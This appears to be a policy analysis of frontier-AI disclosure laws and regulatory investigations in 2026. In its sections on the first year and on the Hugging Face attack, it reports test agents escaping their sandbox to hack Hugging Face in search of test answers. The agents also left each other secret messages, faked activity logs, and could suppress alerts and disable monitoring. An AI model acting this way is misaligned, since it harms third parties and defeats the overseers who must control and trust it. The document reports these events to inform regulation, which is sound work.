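A developer must report an incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The EU Code also requires an investigation of the root cause and the safeguards that failed.

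### Redactions, false statements and penalties

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 does not require them to send the full text to any official, whereas under the EU Code the AI Office receives trade secrets that are withheld from the public.

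A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management of that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. A company would probably break this rule if it announced that its safety advisers had supported a release when they had advised delay, but probably not if it kept quiet about their advice. The ban makes voluntary answers about a decision more trustworthy, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to allow fewer of them.

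The sixth answer can also come from employees. Staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may go to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. The company may not retaliate. A safety adviser whom the chief executive overruled could use this protection, but would need evidence of such a danger or violation beyond their own disagreement with the decision.

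Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is far less. The act does not specify how to count violations, so a missing report might count as one violation or as a separate violation for each day it is late.

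### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law closely follows California's. It applies from 1 January 2027 to models developed, deployed or operating in New York.

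The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amendments, uses the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53, so it does not cover influence campaigns either. The two acts differ as follows.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten |
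| Reasons for a particular release | Not required | Not required |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office agrees to |
| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
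| Separate disclosure statement | None | Identity, main owners and contacts, renewed at least every two years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |

The two states' rules on the deployment decision differ only in the level of detail they require. Both require the framework to explain how the developer reviews its test results and safeguards before it deploys a model. New York could object to a framework that says only that senior leaders consider the evidence, and ask who they are, what they receive and what happens when they disagree. Developers will probably publish one framework for both states, in which case Californians would also benefit from the added detail. But the framework would describe only the company's usual procedure. If the chief executive departed from it for a particular model, neither state would require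 the transparency report to mention the departure expressly, although failing to follow the framework would be a violation.

New York also creates a new office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the act, and makes large developers pay for it. The office decides the form of the disclosure statement and what information it must contain. The topics listed in the act concern the company's identity rather than how it tests models, so using the statement to ask about release decisions might face a legal challenge. The office may share summaries of internal-use risk with other government bodies at its discretion, while California's act expressly allows sharing incident and whistleblower reports but does not mention the summaries.

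### GPT-6 Astra beside the six questions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, eight months after SB 53 took effect. The table compares what the act requires developers to publish with what OpenAI published in its frameworks, system card and announcements.

| Question | Required in public by SB 53 | Public answer for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| What did the evaluation find? | Summary of the assessment results | Answered: the system card covers capability and alignment tests |
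| Against which threshold? | The framework's general account of thresholds | Answered for cybersecurity: Critical, with the definition in full |
| Which safeguards? | The framework's general approach, and steps taken for the model | Answered in outline: monitoring, protections against cyber misuse, and limits on who gets the strongest cyber capabilities |
| What risk remained? | Not expressly required | No published assessment apparent |
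| What did the developer decide? | Release date and any general restrictions on use | Answered: a staged release from 3 September |
| Who decided, and on whose advice? | The framework's general account of governance | General rule only: the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the advisory group's view of Astra is not public |

The two missing answers are the ones SB 53 does not clearly require. This example shows that a developer can disclose everything the act clearly requires and still leave out how much risk it accepted and whether its advisers agreed. A single model isn't enough to show that the law caused this pattern, especially since OpenAI was publishing system cards before SB 53 existed.

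California may be able to get the fourth answer without new legislation. SB 53 requires developers to summarise the results of risk assessments made under their frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires an internal assessment of the risk left after safeguards. If that counts as an assessment of catastrophic risk under the framework, OpenAI should summarise its result, subject to redactions. The Attorney General could test this reading, but it is again unclear which of OpenAI's documents is its framework under SB 53. The sixth answer is harder to get this way, because an adviser's recommendation may not count as the result of a risk assessment.

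### The first year

The first major test of SB 53's incident rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators OpenAI had chosen to admit.

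The first three kinds of incident require death, injury or damage on a huge scale, and none of these appears to have occurred. It is less clear whether the fourth kind, deception of the developer, occurred. Mission Local reports that METR's investigators found the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs during an evaluation. SB 53 exempts deception only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and this evaluation tested hacking ability, so it was not obviously designed to make a model deceive its developer. To count, the deception would also have had to show materially increased catastrophic risk, which people could dispute. METR's findings came out about two weeks after Snow spoke, so his judgment may have rested on less evidence.

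The July 2025 version of California's bill would have made the case for reporting stronger, because it covered deception that subverted a developer's controls without requiring proof of increased catastrophic risk. New York adopted California's narrower wording, so its 72-hour deadline would not have applied if the hack did not qualify. The EU's rules apparently did cover the hack, in the view of Herbosch and Bastians.

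OpenAI has since asked California to go further. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that in August OpenAI called for a duty to monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security controls and expose that company's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack is an obvious example of such conduct.

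It is harder to tell whether developers are following the parts of SB 53 about release. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the act. No published study appears to have compared developers' frameworks and transparency reports with the statute. The state's first annual report on incidents is due from January 2027, but it will contain only anonymised totals and won't cover the quality of the documents developers publish.

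*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report of November 2026 by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, treats SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. It calls the act a "critical first step" and identifies choices that California still has to make, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. It also urges the state to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. That advice fits the events of the summer, when the most useful evidence came from outside the act's reporting system. Some of the people involved have since moved to organisations with an interest in the outcome. One of the writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and an adviser to the report now works at OpenAI.

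Other assessments disagree about whether disclosure is the right approach. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (January 2026) concluded that SB 53 produces only "disclosure of intentions", whereas controlling catastrophic risk requires proven capabilities and verified compliance. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

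Stanford's description fits the framework better than it fits the rest of the act, which also requires developers to summarise actual test results and keep their promises. But its point about verification is strong, because SB 53 as passed has no routine check on whether a published summary matches the evidence behind it. California has since passed SB 813 and AB 1405 on outside assessors and auditors, and Illinois will require audits from 2028.

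### The proposal to report within 48 hours

California published recommendations for new AI safety legislation on 18 November 2026, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). A panel of four experts wrote them after the summer's attacks. CalMatters reports that the recommendations would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, widen incident reporting, and let the state shut down dangerous systems. They have no legal force unless the Legislature acts on them.

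A developer that discovered an incident at noon on 1 March would have until noon on 3 March to report it, instead of until 16 March. New York's deadline would be noon on 4 March if the clock started at the same time. California already has a 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life, so the change would matter most for incidents whose danger is serious but less immediate, such as a model that has learned to evade monitoring. Other developers might be running similar models, and under the current deadline they could go two weeks without knowing about the danger.

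A report written after two days will often be incomplete or wrong, because investigators may need weeks to establish what a model did. This problem is manageable because SB 53 requires only a short description at first and lets developers amend it later.

Widening the reporting requirement matters more than shortening the deadline. If the Hugging Face attack did not count as a critical safety incident, neither a 15-day nor a 48-hour deadline would have required a report. The panel also wants to extend whistleblower protection to former employees and to contractors, whom lawmakers removed from SB 53 in 2025. The panel would also require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

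None of the recommendations that CalMatters lists would specifically require a developer to explain why it released a model. But the panel proposes state standards for transparency, and lawmakers could use these to bring back the duty they dropped in 2025. They would need to change when that duty applies. If it covered every model that had reached one of the developer's own thresholds, a company could not avoid explaining a release by declaring that its safeguards had removed the risk.

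## What regulators demand once an investigation has begun

Once officials open an investigation, they can demand internal documents, written answers and sometimes testimony, including on matters that no disclosure duty covers. For GPT-6 Astra, an investigator could ask for the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, the Safeguards Report behind it and the message in which the chief executive approved the release. These documents would answer the fourth and sixth questions of the decision record, which SB 53 leaves open. A developer may resist such demands by claiming legal privilege, secrecy or free speech.

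### The attack on Hugging Face

Most of the demands so far stem from one event. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not yet released, in a supposedly isolated environment, City & State PA (2026) reports. AI agents running on the models escaped, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. California later said that there were about 700 agents and that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for the answers to the test. They got into five customer datasets and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

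OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said that no human had directed the agents' actions. It also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). A regulator would need internal records to find out who decided to run the test without that monitoring and whether anyone had advised against it.

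### The EU's requests for information

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission order the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over its documentation and any further information needed to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission can do this before it opens formal proceedings. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Officials can only ask for information to check compliance, but that still lets them ask about most of a release decision, because an adviser's warning that the safeguards were too weak would help show whether a developer had met its duties under Article 55.

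If the answers are not enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The Office can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, and it can ask for access to the model through the developer's programming interface or to the source code. This helps most with the first question of a decision record, because documents show only the score the developer recorded, and a new test is needed to find out whether a more determined tester would have got a higher one. The Office does not appear to have used Article 92 yet.

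The maximum fine for inadequate safeguards is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Act sets the same maximum for a developer that answers a request misleadingly or refuses access for an evaluation. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion for a misleading answer.

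The first requests under this power, issued on 29 August, came in two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor a model once it is on the market. The other, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures about their summer incidents insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were new. The topics Virkkunen listed match those of the August requests, but Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the Office acted on the advice of its scientific panel, which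 she had convened on 9 October.

On 6 November, the Office followed up with more specific questions to the two companies. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that these gave no overall picture and that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press. Even after those reports, the Office had to ask for a simple count. A developer can meet the Code's duty to report serious incidents without giving a total.

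The August requests also show how slow this route can be. They were sent five days before OpenAI released Astra, and the Office was still analysing the replies in early November. On 4 December, Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026) relayed a report that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies as early as that month.

If it does, the companies may argue that the Act does not apply. Some legal experts think it covers only models that are already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Under this reading, the developer's duties begin only after it has lost control of the model. The Office could then ask about the damage but might struggle to demand records of earlier decisions about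 how to run the test. OpenAI's argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on sale in the EU at the time.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can issue a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, while it is still deciding whether to sue. No federal statute requires developers to explain a model's release, so the FTC relies on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices.

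The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* (Curi, 2026). Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also plans to compel top executives to testify. These details come from one unnamed person, but an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas themselves to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

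The FTC can compare what a company promised with what it did by asking for both marketing material and incident records. Suppose a developer tells customers that it tests every model in a secure environment, but its internal messages show that staff knew the environment was leaking. The FTC could argue that the company deceived its customers, even though no law required the secure environment. The same reasoning could apply if a company published a safety framework with a rule about halting development and then ignored that rule.

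Like SB 53, this theory gives companies a reason to promise less. The FTC could also allege unfairness, which does not depend on a false statement. It would then have to show that the practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, which is hard when a test went wrong but harmed few people.

Testimony would be especially useful for the sixth question, because an adviser's warning may be missing from the file. FTC lawyers could ask a chief executive under oath what the advisers recommended. If a company refuses a demand, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order compliance. The refusal carries no automatic fine, but a company that defies the court risks being held in contempt. Knowingly lying to the agency is a crime.

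The FTC also intends to send demands to third-party AI organisations. METR, which has published a report on the Hugging Face attack, holds the kind of evidence the agency wants. Its records could help the FTC check OpenAI's claims about itself. But if developers expect an evaluator's notes to reach a law enforcement agency, they may give fewer evaluators access.

### The Super Intelligence Force's reporting demand

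The White House says developers must report incidents to it without waiting for a subpoena. The demand comes from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair.

The Force issued the demand on 9 October, after Anthropic told the government about incidents it had discovered in late September. One of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, none of which the department had processed. Police in Philadelphia also said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder. In response, the Force said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo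 and Fried, 2026) contains the full statement.

The Force cited no statute, only a national security obligation and a memorandum of understanding with the leading laboratories, apparently the voluntary White House accord. It specified no penalty, did not define an "incident", and addressed "all companies", including those that never signed anything. The demand therefore appears to be political pressure without legal force of its own, though it may still influence companies that want government contracts and goodwill.

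The FTC might be able to give the accord some legal weight. If a company publicly promised to follow it and then secretly did not, the agency could call the promise deceptive. Nobody appears to have tested this argument on the accord.

The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it until 12 February 2027, or 120 days, to decide how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards).

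On 3 December the accord's signatories also agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The government could later subpoena the reports that the auditors and committees write, though neither step by itself gives it decision records.

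### California's subpoena and lawsuit

In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further, opening an investigation in September and serving OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th. California law lets him demand documents and testimony in an investigation and ask a court to enforce the demand.

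In 2025 Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring under a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report. The committee's records would show whether anyone with authority questioned a release.

On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges they knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. He also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling his investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. His office says OpenAI has not answered "detailed questions" about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the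 public*. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public knew of about a third of them. But the 80 are cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out. An agent that briefly reached a forbidden website might count towards one total and not the other. OpenAI might also have been preparing to publish more cases. Without the list of incidents and the definition used to compile it, nobody outside the case can tell how much OpenAI held back.

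OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He called the company's response to the attack "extensive and transparent", citing the technical and independent reports it had published and its stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also said OpenAI had shared information with the attorney general and would keep doing so.

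Press accounts of the complaint describe two claims, neither under SB 53. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is public nuisance, a claim about harm to a whole community. The complaint could still cite SB 53 in its details, because a plaintiff can base an allegation of an "unlawful" practice on a breach of another statute. Leaving SB 53 out of the main claims would be understandable, since a state official had said in August that the attack did not meet the act's reporting threshold. The Unfair Competition Law also covers misleading statements about ordinary security, which SB 53's narrower ban may not cover.

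Bonta seeks fines of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, much less than the maximum of $1 million under SB 53. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the fines would total $400,000, but it could count many more violations by looking at individual statements or customers. The court orders he seeks matter more than the fines because they could change how OpenAI tests its models. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

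### Whether the demands punish candour

California's complaint relies partly on information that OpenAI volunteered. It cites, for example, OpenAI's report from early October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI also gave investigators the figure of more than 80 incidents. A rival that monitors its agents less closely would have fewer incidents to admit and might look safer. Company lawyers could conclude that it is better not to look for problems, or at least not to write them down.

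Some federal officials share this worry. In November the Super Intelligence Force urged agencies to limit legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, so that AI companies would report serious ones, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* instead describes the relief as protection for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. Relief for victims would not encourage a developer to admit that its own model had carried out an attack.

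The case for compulsory demands is that voluntary disclosure had left large gaps. The AI Office did not know how many incidents there had been, even after receiving incident reports. If California is right, the public had heard of 27 of more than 80 cases, and the higher number came out only because the state investigated. Companies also choose what to volunteer, so their disclosures are least reliable about embarrassing facts.

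On present evidence, this justifies the demands for information. The objection about candour applies more strongly to penalties. A regulator could reduce the problem by penalising promptly reported incidents less than hidden ones, and false or late answers more than either. The EU already fines developers for misleading replies, separately from the incident itself. A developer that cooperated fully would still face liability for serious harm, but it would have less to gain from silence.

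Whether investigators use subpoenas or offer leniency, they can obtain only what a developer has noticed and written down. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. OpenAI's suggestion that California should require monitoring of models under training and testing would help, because it would create the records that investigators later need.

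## Legal limits on compelled disclosure

A developer with complete records may still have legal grounds to refuse to publish them or hand them over. Each ground applies to different parts of a decision record.

| Limit | Answers it mainly protects | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| US free speech law | The remaining risk and the reasons for the decision | Statements that US law compels, including some confidential ones |
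| Federal pre-emption | All six | State laws only |
| Trade secrets | Test methods behind the findings, and the design of safeguards | Mainly publication |
| Legal privilege | Advice behind the decision | Demands for lawyers' communications and documents prepared for lawsuits |
| National security law | Findings on weapons and cyberattack | Publication, and filings with foreign regulators |
| Danger of helping attackers | Details of the findings and safeguards | Mainly publication |

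### Three tests for compelled speech

A US law that makes a company publish information about its product regulates the company's speech, so the company can challenge it under the First Amendment. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out three tests that a court might apply, including strict scrutiny and an intermediate test named after the *Central Hudson* case. Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. The *Central Hudson* test applies to commercial speech and requires that the law directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

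The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. Under *Zauderer*, a state may compel a commercial disclosure that is purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive this test, so companies usually argue that courts should not apply it.

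The Supreme Court made compelled disclosures easier to challenge in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), when it struck down a California law requiring notices at pregnancy centres that oppose abortion. The notice about state-funded services was factual, but the Court held that its subject, abortion, was too controversial for the lenient *Zauderer* test. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, later rejected compulsory cancer warnings for two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the risks. A law that made a developer warn customers that its model could help a novice build a biological weapon might face the same objection.

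In 2024 the Ninth Circuit also blocked two California laws that required companies to write reports. The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* made social media companies report how they handled content such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges suggested that the state could require companies to disclose their existing policies, but not make them address politically fraught topics in the state's terms. The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required online businesses to assess the risks their products posed to children and describe how they would reduce those risks. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law made businesses give opinions about harmful content. It held that keeping the reports confidential did not remove the free speech problem. A state therefore can't avoid the First Amendment just by having developers send their risk judgments confidentially to an official.

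### The 2026 rulings

The first test of an AI transparency law is xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. On 4 March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test, since the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

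xAI appealed. When the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November, the judges appeared sceptical of the company's position and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

The climate decision, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, is more useful for release decisions. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains that on 9 November a divided panel let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. Those figures are factual and relevant to investors, and the requirement passed the intermediate test. The panel found that two other requirements probably fail strict scrutiny. One was to report emissions by suppliers,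 customers and other third parties, which the panel considered too remote from the company's own business. The other was to report climate-related financial risk, which calls for predictive, subjective and potentially ideological judgments. These findings are preliminary, and further review is possible.

### A score and a judgment

A state that wanted a complete record of a decision might require a developer to publish two sentences: "the model scored X on test Y" and "we judge the remaining risk acceptable".

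A requirement to disclose the score is less vulnerable to a legal challenge. The score is a past result that outsiders can check and buyers can use to compare models, so it resembles a company's figure for its own emissions. A court following Bernal would probably treat it as commercial speech and ask whether the state had demanded more disclosure than it needed.

A developer could still object that a test score reflects contested choices, such as whether a refusal counts as a success. FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026) says the judges in *Sanchez* looked for a line between standardised data and narrative based on judgment. Most tests of dangerous capabilities have no accepted standard. The link to commerce is also weaker if the developer uses the model only internally, because nobody is deciding whether to buy it.

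The sentence about remaining risk is more open to challenge because it has both features that troubled the court in *Sanchez*. It is a prediction that depends partly on what customers and attackers will do, and it includes a value judgment about how much danger to the public is tolerable. If a court applied strict scrutiny, the state would have a strong interest in preventing mass deaths, but it would have to show that a less intrusive rule would not work. The developer could propose a rule that required it to disclose the evidence and let others judge the risk.

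SB 53 does not require developers to declare publicly that the risk of a release was acceptable. In 2025 lawmakers dropped a duty that would have come much closer, by requiring developers to publish their reasoning for a release that posed catastrophic risk. If lawmakers bring it back, they can reduce the legal risk by asking about events. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to seek facts instead of judgments, tie them to the product and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. A state could ask which threshold the developer applied from its own framework, which safeguards were running, who approved the release and when, and whether the safety advisers had recommended it. The developer could answer all of these without declaring the risk acceptable.

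This approach has a weakness on the sixth question, whether an advisory panel supported a release. The answer is factual, but few customers choose a model because of it, so a court might not call it commercial speech. In *Sanchez*, one judge would have blocked even the basic emissions reports, reasoning that information does not become commercial merely because investors find it useful.

Free speech law gives a developer less protection in an investigation, because a subpoena for an existing memo does not normally make the company write an opinion it doesn't want to express. The First Amendment doesn't restrict the EU's AI Office, which is one reason the EU can use the Model Report to require a justification that California might struggle to compel.

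### Federal attempts to override state law

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force that would do nothing except contest state AI laws. Under the order, a state also loses its eligibility for part of the federal broadband funding if its AI laws count as "onerous", and the Commerce Department has to identify state laws that may compel developers to disclose information unconstitutionally. The order itself cancels no state law, because it is only a president's instruction to his own officials. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law, as does a regulation that an agency makes within powers Congress has given it.

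The litigation has so far produced no ruling on that question. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but the state replaced the act in May before any court decided, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July the FTC sought comments on a proposed policy statement that a federal regulatory scheme overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Colorado had already repealed its law by then, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The 2024 act concerned discrimination by automated systems, so even a federal victory might not have decided whether states can require safety reports on frontier models.

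The Justice Department has since merged its task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which takes over the old group's open cases and staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new task force mainly coordinates enforcement against misuse of AI, but National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the old group's work among its functions, so the department could still bring more suits against states.

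Political pressure has had more effect than the courts. In February a White House office wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. But six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI.

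Congress could decide by statute whether federal law overrides state AI laws, but it has not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A bipartisan House draft would have banned state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In June, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing such a three-year ban, and in September nearly half the country's attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI without overriding state laws, according to Steele (2026) in *AGs Push Congress To Regulate AI But Not Preempt State Laws*.

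The wording of the FRONTIER Act would affect all six questions. The July text would probably prevent California from adding a duty to explain releases. Under Representative Trahan's November outline, California could add one if its law were more protective than the federal act. Her approach may have better prospects in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers with the majorities Lau and colleagues describe. But it would create a new dispute over which law is "more protective" when one requires a faster report and the other a fuller one.

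### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because rivals do not know it, and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. xAI claimed trade secret protection for the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them. In a passage quoted by SoylentNews, xAI argued that if OpenAI learned of an important dataset xAI was using, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it too.

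Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. The Ninth Circuit requires a company to identify a secret precisely enough to distinguish it from common knowledge in the field (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*). xAI had not shown how its datasets or cleaning methods differed from its competitors'.

By this standard, a developer would struggle to claim a whole decision record as a trade secret. It might protect the prompts and tools that its testers used to draw out a model's abilities, or the design of a misuse filter, since rivals could copy these. Test scores are harder to protect, especially if the developer advertises favorable ones. The name of the executive who approved a release has little value to a rival, and the fact that an adviser's warning would embarrass the developer does not make it a trade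 secret.

xAI also relies on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking property without compensation. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) notes that AB 2013 covers systems released before the law existed, whose developers had no warning that they would have to disclose anything. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data. It held that trade secrets are property, but that a company which submits data knowing the government may publish it has no reasonable expectation of secrecy. A disclosure duty that applies only to future models is therefore easier to defend.

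### Privilege, national security and hazardous details

Legal privilege mostly limits disclosure of the legal advice behind a decision. In the US, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. It does not cover the underlying facts, so sending test results to a lawyer does not make the results privileged. The work-product doctrine separately protects documents prepared for expected litigation. But in 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report without any lawsuit. For the same reason, a developer would struggle to withhold a safety review that its framework requires before every release.

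Developers could still gain some protection from disclosure by having lawyers run the review and give the advice. A regulator could respond by requiring a separate factual record of the test results, the recommendation and the approval. California says OpenAI left some of its questions unanswered. If OpenAI relied on privilege for any of them, a judge could make it list the withheld documents and justify each claim.

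National security law can prevent disclosure even when the developer is willing. The US Atomic Energy Act treats some information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it. If a tester gets a correct and sensitive design detail out of a model, the developer may be barred from publishing the transcript or sending it to EU regulators. Government testers can also impose secrecy on results that draw on classified knowledge. The threshold, the safeguards and the name of the person who made the decision would seldom need to be kept secret for these reasons.

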